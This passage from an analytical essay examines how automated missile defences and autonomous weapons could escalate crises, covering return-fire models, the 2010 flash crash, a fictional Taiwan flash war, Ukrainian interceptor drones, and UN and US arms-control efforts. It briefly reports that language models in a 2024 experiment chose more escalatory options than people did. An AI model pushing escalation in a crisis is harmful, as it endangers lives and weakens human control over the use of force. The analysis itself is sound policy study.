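Chance also matters when an exchange is small. If the number of replies to each shot follows a Poisson distribution (a standard model for counts) with an average of 1.2, an exchange that begins with one shot dies out on its own about 69 per cent of the time, compared with about 2 per cent for one that begins with ten. Two automated forces could therefore have several clashes that came to nothing and still be at risk of a runaway exchange, so a record of harmless incidents would be weak evidence of safety.

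Two features of the model also limit the danger. First, ammunition runs out. At g = 1.2, two sides with 100 shots between them would use them up in about 160 seconds. Second, the two sides need not behave alike. If one fires 1.2 shots in reply to each shot and the other fires 0.8, the number of shots is multiplied by 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96 every two rounds, so the exchange slowly fades even though only one side shows restraint. Altmann and Sauer similarly say that their mechanism would not operate against an opponent without autonomous weapons.

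A state could fully automate interception while people kept control of return fire. It would lose some speed in attack, but little protection against missiles already in the air. This weakens the claim that every state has to delegate decisions to machines if a rival does.

### The flash crash of 2010

Algorithms have already escalated against each other in financial markets. American share prices collapsed in the flash crash of 6 May 2010, and high-speed computer trading played an essential part, according to Altmann and Sauer. Leys describes such crashes as tit-for-tat loops of selling that move too fast for people to recognise until they are over. Together the programs produce a result that nobody wanted, although each follows a rule that makes sense to its owner.

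Another automatic rule stopped the fall in 2010. Market supervisors had set up "circuit breakers", which suspend trading when prices move too far. The supervisors have improved them since, though Altmann and Sauer wrote in 2017 that small crashes and interventions still happened every day.

The crash is good evidence that interacting programs can surprise their owners, but weaker evidence that interacting weapons would, because a sell order takes effect almost at once and a missile has to fly to its target. Traders can also keep selling for much longer than a launcher can keep firing. The analogy is closest for cyberattacks and jamming, which have almost no flight time and don't use up missiles.

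In other ways war would be worse than the stock market. Prices can recover after a crash, but a sunken ship and its crew can't. A market also has an authority that can force all traders to stop at once, while states have no such authority above them. A government that halts its own weapons can't be sure that its enemy will do the same or believe that the first shots were a mistake. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* notes how difficult it is to show that a software failure was an accident.

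It would be far more dangerous for a navy to stop intercepting alone than to stop returning fire alone. If it stops intercepting, the missiles already on their way hit its ships. If it stops returning fire for five minutes, its interceptors can keep protecting those ships while people find out what has happened. The lack of a common authority is therefore a serious problem for forces that have combined interception and return fire in one automatic system, and a smaller one for forces that have kept them separate.

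Altmann and Sauer also give a much slower example. In April 2011 two booksellers' pricing programs reacted to each other until an out-of-print biology textbook cost $23.7 million on Amazon. Either seller could have stepped in at any time, but it took weeks before one did. People can interrupt a slow process only if someone is watching it, and a supervisor who has learned to trust an automated defence might overlook a gradual escalation as the booksellers did.

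### Johnson's flash war

Johnson has written a fictional flash war set in the Taiwan Strait in 2025. Before it begins, China and the United States have both rushed to deploy software that interprets the situation and recommends what to do, without finishing its testing.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 06:30 | A Taiwanese patrol boat collides with an autonomous Chinese vessel and sinks it |
| 07:15 | Cyber intrusions increase, and Chinese mobile nuclear launchers begin to move |
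| 07:20 | The American software recommends a show of force |
| 07:25 | The White House authorises an autonomous bomber's flight over the strait |
| 07:45 | The Chinese software advises a limited strike on American forces, including the base on Guam |
| 07:50 | Chinese military leaders authorise the strike |
| 07:55 | The American software warns of the attack and recommends a limited nuclear strike |

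A limited nuclear exchange follows, and millions of people die before both sides agree to stop. The recommendation to use nuclear weapons comes less than an hour and a half after the collision.

Events in Johnson's story move very fast for a crisis, but not at machine speed, and humans are in the loop at every important step. Leaders take about five minutes to approve the bomber flight and five more to approve the attack on Guam. Neither side has deployed fully autonomous weapons, and political leaders in both capitals authorise the nuclear exchange.

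The story therefore illustrates a different danger from the one Altmann and Sauer describe. Each program treats the other side's reaction as new evidence of hostile intent, and leaders who have come to depend on the program accept its assessments. Their inability to check the advice independently is a bigger problem than any lack of time. Afterwards, the designers can't explain how the software reached its recommendations, and the investigators have no proper logs to examine. Neither a ban on autonomous weapons nor a rule that people must approve each strike would have prevented this.

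A story can show that a sequence of events is conceivable, but not how likely it is. This one depends on leaders on both sides accepting advice to attack within minutes, whereas the people who received false warnings in 1979, 1980 and 1983 looked for reasons to doubt them. The plot also doesn't involve air and missile defence. The scenario is useful mainly as a reminder that two automated systems can respond to each other through the decisions of the people who are supposed to interrupt that loop.

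### From one engagement to a war

Machines could fight an entire engagement without taking control of the war. People decide beforehand where to send the ships and which mode to turn on. In the example with 100 shots, the launchers are empty in under three minutes, and reloading takes much longer. Somebody then has to choose between continuing, negotiating and escalating. The Chinese writers whom Kania describes also leave this role to people.

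However, the leaders making that choice would have to deal with whatever the machines had already done. Horowitz and colleagues distinguish two ways a state can escalate without meaning to. It escalates accidentally when it does something it never intended, for instance because a weapon malfunctions, and inadvertently when it acts on purpose but doesn't know that the act crosses an enemy's red line. An autonomous weapon could cause inadvertent escalation by hitting a command post that conventional and nuclear forces share.

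They also consider a third party that wants two of its enemies to fight each other. It could hack one side's autonomous weapon and direct it at a target that both sides had so far spared. This would be the first shot in the return-fire model. The victim would have little time to work out who had really fired it, especially in the middle of a battle.

Leys thinks even a weapon's owner might not foresee when it would shoot. A system that had learned its own tactics could adopt a strategy of striking first that its commanders had never considered. Making the system perfectly predictable would remove this risk but leave it vulnerable to a more adaptable enemy. Past encounters between two countries' systems also wouldn't be a reliable guide for long, because each country would keep replacing its software and the new systems may behave differently.

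This worry applies more to future swarms than to guns that follow fixed rules, such as Phalanx. Altmann and Sauer treat these guns as precursors of the autonomous weapons they fear. An interceptor battery is more like those autonomous weapons if it learns in service, roams over a wide area or chooses targets on the ground.

Automation could also slow the political side of a crisis. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that software that interprets large amounts of sensor data could reassure leaders that no surprise attack was under way. An enemy who knew this would have less reason to try one. Leaders could then feel able to wait for hours even if their military's machines fire within seconds. This works only if leaders trust the reassuring reports as much as the alarming ones.

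### Games and simulations

Wargames have so far tested a related question, whether states are more likely to use force when they can send uncrewed aircraft. Altmann and Sauer cite *Game of Drones*, an exercise that the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reported on in 2016. They say it confirmed that states are more likely to do so, because leaders face bigger obstacles to sending crewed aircraft. The exercise bears on how a first clash might begin, but it concerns the choices of human players, so it can't show what two automated forces would do once they were shooting at each other.

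In the 2024 experiment, language models often chose more escalatory options than people did. That finding is relevant to Johnson's scenario, in which software advises leaders, but much less relevant to a radar-guided gun, which doesn't choose between diplomatic and military responses.

Leys considers the board game Go the clearest case of machines behaving unpredictably with each other. After the program AlphaGo defeated the world's best player in 2017, its developers released games it had played against itself. Experts found the strategies so strange that they described them as coming "from an alternate dimension". Kania, however, reports that AlphaGo's victories persuaded influential strategists in the Chinese military that AI could help to command in war.

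Go is easier for a machine than war because both players see the whole board, the rules never change and a program can practise millions of times. War has none of these features, so software might do worse there than AlphaGo did at Go, and its mistakes could be as unfamiliar as its good moves. The Go games support Leys's point about surprise, but they can't be used to estimate g, which depends on what commanders set their weapons to shoot at.

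### Drones against drones in Ukraine

Ukraine provides evidence from combat, because its forces now use drones to shoot down Russian attack drones, usually Shaheds, which are one-way drones of Iranian design. These interceptors became one of the key factors in the country's defence over the year to August 2026, according to *Як дрони-перехоплювачі полюють на "Шахеди"* (2026), an explainer by the Ukrainian news agency РБК-Україна.

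In June 2026 several Ukrainian outlets reported that interceptors had begun shooting down Shaheds autonomously. Богапов (2026), in *ШI-перехоплення*, reported that a developer in Brave1, Ukraine's defence-technology cluster, had automated 95 per cent of the process, and that the system had passed its first combat trials over the Kharkiv region. According to KP.UA's *Українські дрони почали самостійно збивати "шахеди"* (2026), the operator now only has to choose the target.

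The new system takes over the work of a pilot, who would otherwise have to chase a moving target through a camera, but a person still decides what the drone should attack. That decision matters more than one would think from the 95 per cent figure, because it makes the system only semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's definitions, however much of the flying the drone does by itself.

Most of the change was also still to come. Two months later, РБК-Україна's *Штучний інтелект допомагає знищувати "Шахеди"* (2026) described more basic aids that help an operator lock on to a target and stay locked on. Only some drone systems had them, and on the others the pilot presumably still had to steer all the way to the target. By the summer of 2026, machines could carry out most of an interception, but skilled people remained central to the defence as a whole.

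Faster targets are increasing the pressure to automate. Katola (2026), in *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills*, reports that faster Russian drones can cut the reaction time of Ukraine's mobile fire groups from about a minute to as little as six seconds. The new drones would have to fly ten times as fast as the old ones for speed alone to explain this, so in the worst cases the crews must also be detecting them later. Ukraine has responded partly with a new interceptor, which has shot down its first jet-powered drones.

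On the attacking side, people are losing their place in the loop because of jamming rather than because they decide too slowly. Jamming cuts the link between drone and pilot, so a drone that can't finish the attack alone is likely to miss. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (October 2026) described the growing use of drones with AI that can guide themselves to a target, which may make jamming less effective. Giving pilots more time to decide wouldn't remove this reason for delegating.

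A guided attack drone and a largely automatic interceptor may already meet with no person steering either in the last few seconds. But this is still only interception, because when an interceptor destroys a Shahed, Russian commanders plan the next raid and no algorithm launches another drone in reply. That would change if either side let its drones act without human approval to find and attack the crews that had launched the enemy's drones.

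## Limits that could keep automated defences from escalating a crisis

Ukraine's automatic interceptors chase incoming drones but not the crews who launched them. Armed forces can build restrictions like this into a weapon or write them into the orders for using it. Each restriction prevents a particular kind of accident but usually makes the defence less protective.

### Limits on automatic fire

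Under the *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), a draft by a United Nations group of government experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems, states should restrict the types of target a weapon may engage by itself, as well as where, for how long and how many times it may do so. People should also be able to deactivate the weapon quickly, and it shouldn't make significant changes to its own mission without them.

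Limits on area and time mainly protect airliners and friendly aircraft. In the earlier example, with 10,000 harmless tracks and 10 hostile ones, half of the classifier's alarms were false. If a commander allowed automatic fire only over a stretch of sea with 100 harmless tracks, and all 10 attackers crossed it, about 1 per cent of the alarms there would be false. But an enemy who learned where the zone ended could fly around it, perhaps along the corridor that the commander had left out to protect airliners. The crew would then have to approve each shot at those attackers.

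Capping the number of shots limits the damage if the software goes wrong, and barely weakens the defence if commanders set the cap sensibly. Suppose eight of the slower missiles attack a ship and each interceptor has a 70 per cent chance of a kill. With a cap of ten launches, about one missile gets through on average. With a cap of 20, the ship has only about a 0.1 per cent chance of running out of permitted launches before it destroys all eight.

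Restricting automatic fire to incoming weapons should protect crewed aircraft, but only if the software can distinguish them from missiles. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 believed it was an incoming missile. Criteria based on speed and altitude are safer than a general "missile" label, because no airliner cruises at Mach 2.5 or three metres above the sea. However, the restriction may let a hostile aircraft get close enough to fire before a person approves a shot at it. If the aircraft releases four missiles, the ship needs nearly six interceptors on average to deal with them, when one or two might have stopped the aircraft.

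A ban on automatic return fire slows the runaway exchange in the return-fire model enough for leaders to intervene, but it also lets the enemy's launcher survive longer. If the launcher fires one of the Mach 2.5 missiles every 30 seconds and a person takes two minutes to approve a strike on it, four more missiles arrive. If the defence takes three shots at each, the chance that at least one missile gets through is about 10 per cent. The launcher may also drive away before the strike.

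Requiring human approval for any change of mode would prevent a defence from switching itself to automatic fire because it had misread a crisis. The requirement would not weaken a ship's defence if the captain turned on the automatic mode before an expected attack. But if the captain took 20 seconds to turn it on after a Mach 2.5 missile had crossed the horizon, the ship would get one shot instead of three, and the missile's chance of getting through would rise from 2.7 to 30 per cent. A sensible compromise would let software reduce its own authority, for instance when a sensor fails, but never increase it.

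### Separating nuclear from conventional warning

None of these limits on firing would stop leaders from mistaking an attack on shared warning systems for the start of a nuclear war. Separate satellites, radars and command posts would reduce that risk, but a country would have to pay for two sets, and its missile defence would lose some of its best sensors. That loss could severely weaken boost-phase defence. In the earlier example, a quick decision left the interceptor 75 seconds to fly. If losing the nuclear warning satellites delayed the defence by 20 seconds, the interceptor would have only 55 seconds, and the defence would need nearly twice as many interceptors in orbit.

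A cheaper arrangement would let data flow from the nuclear warning network to the missile defence but not back. An error in the defence software then couldn't set off a nuclear alarm. But the satellites would still serve both systems, so an enemy who wanted to weaken the missile defence would have a reason to attack them.

### American rules under revision

Since 2012, American policy under Directive 3000.09 has called for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it doesn't require a person to approve every shot. Sauer (2016), in *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’*, points out that the directive leaves open what level is appropriate, and that officials might decide that in some circumstances the right level is none.

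The Department of Defense already partly treats last-minute defence this way by waiving senior review for supervised local defences against time-critical attacks. Phalanx easily qualifies for the waiver, but an orbital interceptor on automatic fire probably wouldn't, because it would protect a whole country and its supervisors might have no time to stop it. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the department has disclosed little about how it applies the policy, so outsiders can't judge how strict the review is in practice.

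These rules may soon change. The presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update meant to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", as quoted by Senator Ruben Gallego's office. No revised directive appears to have been published by early December, so the 2023 version is still the best guide to American policy. CSIS notes that the memorandum puts the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. Yearly reviews could help the rules keep up with the technology, but they also give a rival less reason to rely on any restraint in them.

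In a letter to the defence secretary, Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would protect service members and allies if a revision shortened testing or left commanders and operators less able to exercise judgement. The concern about testing is well founded for Golden Dome, because proving its software reliable on real launches would take decades. Congress may impose its own rules. A Senate panel has approved some, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), but that doesn't make them law.

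### Russian and Chinese positions

Russia opposes new restrictions more openly than China does. According to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* in September 2026, the Russian delegate said that existing law fully covers weapons with AI and that Russia saw no convincing case for preventive bans or limits. The delegate called human control important but wanted each state to decide what form it should take. A country could therefore give a human supervisor six seconds to intervene and still count that as human control.

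In its much shorter statement, China supported the "continuous development of rules" for new technologies and asked for a mandate that everyone could accept. This wording allows for new rules without committing China to any. Neither statement mentioned missile defence.

Horowitz lists China, France, the United Kingdom and the United States, but not Russia, as having said they won't integrate AI into key decisions about nuclear weapons. Such promises are a better guide to what governments want others to believe than to how their systems work, but other governments can hold them to what they said.

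### Confidence-building measures

Rivals who won't accept binding limits may still agree on steps that make accidental war less likely. These confidence-building measures can include exchanging information, admitting observers, setting rules for military encounters and limiting how ready forces are to fight.

The broadest existing measure is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and sixty countries have endorsed. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* credits it with starting to build shared norms. But it is voluntary and too general to show whether a particular battery is on automatic fire, which a government would want to know in a crisis.

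In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control nuclear weapons. The agreement shows that even close competitors can share an interest in avoiding accidental war. However, it doesn't restrict interceptors, so it would allow a fully automatic missile shield. It would also allow software that gave leaders bad advice, as in Johnson's story, where people approved every step towards nuclear war.

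Horowitz suggests that more countries could promise to keep a person in control of nuclear launches while using AI to recognise patterns in warning data. Such a promise would rule out automatic "dead hand" systems. The countries most worried about losing their leaders or their missiles in a first strike would be the least willing to make it.

Horowitz's other proposal, an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, is more relevant to automated defences. It would be modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement, under which the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged information and gave notice of certain naval activities. He credits that agreement with only mildly reducing the risk of accidental conflict. The new agreement would encourage governments to share information about autonomous systems in the field, and it could build on existing talks between the United States and China about incidents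 at sea.

Neighbouring states could agree on a channel and format for reporting mistaken launches. If an automatic battery near the border fired at a flock of birds, its owner could then explain the mistake within minutes. In the return-fire model, this would make the neighbour less likely to misread the interceptor as an attack. The message would have to arrive before the neighbour fired back, so the agreement would work best between forces that don't return fire automatically.

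A government might also lie about an accident, and the neighbour can't observe how autonomous the battery was. Horowitz therefore expects such an agreement to work best in peacetime. He also thinks it would be difficult to decide what to share. If Washington explained why its classifier had failed, Beijing might learn how to fool it or how to improve its own. Sharing methods that make weapons safer without making them more effective would avoid this, but Horowitz says it is still unclear how that could work technically.

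### The UN talks in late 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which restricts arms that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. The CCW works by consensus, so any of its 128 member states can block a decision. In September 2026 its expert group finished three years of work by agreeing on elements for a possible agreement. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described this as a first step towards talks on a treaty.

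Countries then disagreed about the next step. Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that seven countries wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Peru's ambassador proposed a slower timetable that would produce one by 2028. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject.

The CCW's review conference in November agreed to less than either proposal. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), opposition from the United States, Russia and other military powers blocked a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The experts will instead work on an "instrument" in 2027 and 2028, and only then will governments decide whether it should be binding. The conference's Swiss president defended this as significant progress, while the International Committee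 of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted the lack of a clear mandate. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one.

Existing air defences seem to fall within the experts' description of an autonomous weapon. In a United Nations transcript, the chair explained that the description depends on what a system can do, not on its purpose or main function. The group had considered and rejected wording based on purpose. A weapon also counts if people give it a class of targets and it decides which members to engage, as Phalanx does when its crew sets it to shoot at incoming missiles.

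That description doesn't ban anything by itself. Under the December 2025 draft, states could still use such weapons with "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and the draft said only that they "should" limit the area, duration and number of engagements. The final text may be weaker, since Austria complained that a few delegations had forced late changes and that important paragraphs had disappeared. Turkey put on record that the text allows self-protection within limits a person has authorised beforehand and doesn't require constant human control.

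The talks also focus on humanitarian law, which protects civilians and limits suffering in war, while nuclear rivals worry about a different danger. A defence that can shoot down every retaliatory warhead over an empty ocean might comply with that law and still give its owner's opponent a reason to strike first.

### Altmann and Sauer's case for a ban

Altmann and Sauer want a binding treaty against weapons that make life-and-death decisions without people. They argue that autonomous weapons will spread easily, set off an arms race and interact too fast for anyone to stop them. They also argue that states should act before some have the weapons and others don't, because those with an advantage will be reluctant to give it up.

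They consider three weaker measures and reject each of them:

- A moratorium might buy time, but states could break it easily because the technology also has civilian uses.
- A code of conduct could improve legal reviews of new weapons but wouldn't reduce the danger to stability.
- The leading powers could keep their autonomous weapons away from one another and from nuclear forces. This would address escalation directly, but Altmann and Sauer think the military sacrifice would be too great for those powers to accept.

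Their last objection also applies to their own proposal, because a state unwilling to keep its autonomous weapons away from nuclear forces is unlikely to give up autonomous weapons altogether. They reply that a complete ban has enough benefits, including legal and ethical ones, to justify a larger political effort.

A ban would apply to a use of technology, not to AI itself. Altmann and Sauer compare it with the CCW's 1995 ban on blinding lasers, which left other lasers legal. But Sauer had acknowledged a year earlier that autonomy matters much more to armed forces than blinding lasers did. The chance to act early has also shrunk since 2017, because countries now use weapons that can select and attack targets without human intervention.

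Supporters could negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as governments did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. No single country could then veto the treaty, and it might make the weapons less acceptable everywhere. It would do much less for stability between the United States, Russia and China if they did not join.

### Recording who decided to fire

Even if every major power signed a treaty requiring human control, none could easily check that the others were complying, because one software setting can remove the human from the decision to fire. Altmann and Sauer accept that no state would let foreigners inspect its weapons software. If a state did, it could change the software within minutes of the inspectors leaving.

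One proposal is to check for illegal attacks after the event. Each weapon would carry a "glass box", a secure recorder of all the sensor data and commands exchanged between the machine and its operators. If another state suspected an illegal attack, the owner would hand the encrypted records to an international body. The records could also show how long people had to decide. If they contained 36 approvals in ten seconds, investigators would know that nobody had considered each target.

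Past accidents show how useful a trustworthy recorder could be. The tapes from the USS Vincennes proved that the Iranian airliner had been climbing, though the crew believed otherwise. Nobody outside Iran can establish whether the unit that shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 was in manual or automatic mode, and such a recorder could have settled that.

To stop owners from rewriting the records, the box could calculate a short digital fingerprint of each entry combined with the fingerprint before it. Changing an old entry would then change every later fingerprint. If the owner regularly sent the latest fingerprint to the international body, later tampering would be detectable, and the fingerprints would reveal nothing about the weapon. Altmann and Sauer suggest that blockchain, which links records in this way, might help.

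This protects a record only after the box has made it. If software sends the box a false signal that an operator has pressed the button, the box will preserve a false record. An owner could also claim that the enemy had destroyed the launcher and its recorder, or hide weapons that had no recorder. Glass boxes would therefore help an honest government prove its innocence more than they would expose a determined cheat. They also work too slowly to stop a flash war, though the prospect of an investigation might make commanders more careful.

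### Exempting defences

The military case for exempting defences is that a ship may not survive if its crew has to approve every shot, and that a gun that destroys a missile rarely harms anyone. Sauer, despite wanting a ban, thought an exemption might be reasonable for defences that protect human life and fire only at incoming munitions. The ICRC (2026) proposes rules that would have much the same effect. They would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and allow the rest to target only objects that are military by nature, such as incoming missiles.

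Such an exemption should depend on what a weapon shoots at, not on whether its owner calls it defensive. Sauer's easy cases exclude weapons that fire back at the source of an attack. A drone that can intercept missiles and also bomb their launchers would need two sets of rules, and a rival would again have to trust the software to apply the right set. Boost-phase interceptors are also hard to classify, because a rocket that has just left the ground may be carrying a satellite and isn't yet approaching a target.

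Even a carefully written exemption would leave the defences that matter most for nuclear stability unrestricted. A homeland missile defence system that fires only at falling warheads would be exempt, although it can threaten a rival's ability to retaliate. Banning autonomous attack drones while exempting such a system would reduce the risk of a flash war but hardly affect the incentive to strike first.

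Limits on the number of interceptors would address that incentive more directly, and rivals could check them more easily than they could check software. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty restricted launchers and large radars, which satellites can photograph. A new agreement could also limit interceptors in orbit. Other countries can track satellites, though they might need to inspect them before launch to learn which ones carry weapons. The United States would have to give up much of Golden Dome's planned protection, so it is unlikely to agree unless Russia and China offer substantial limits on their own forces.
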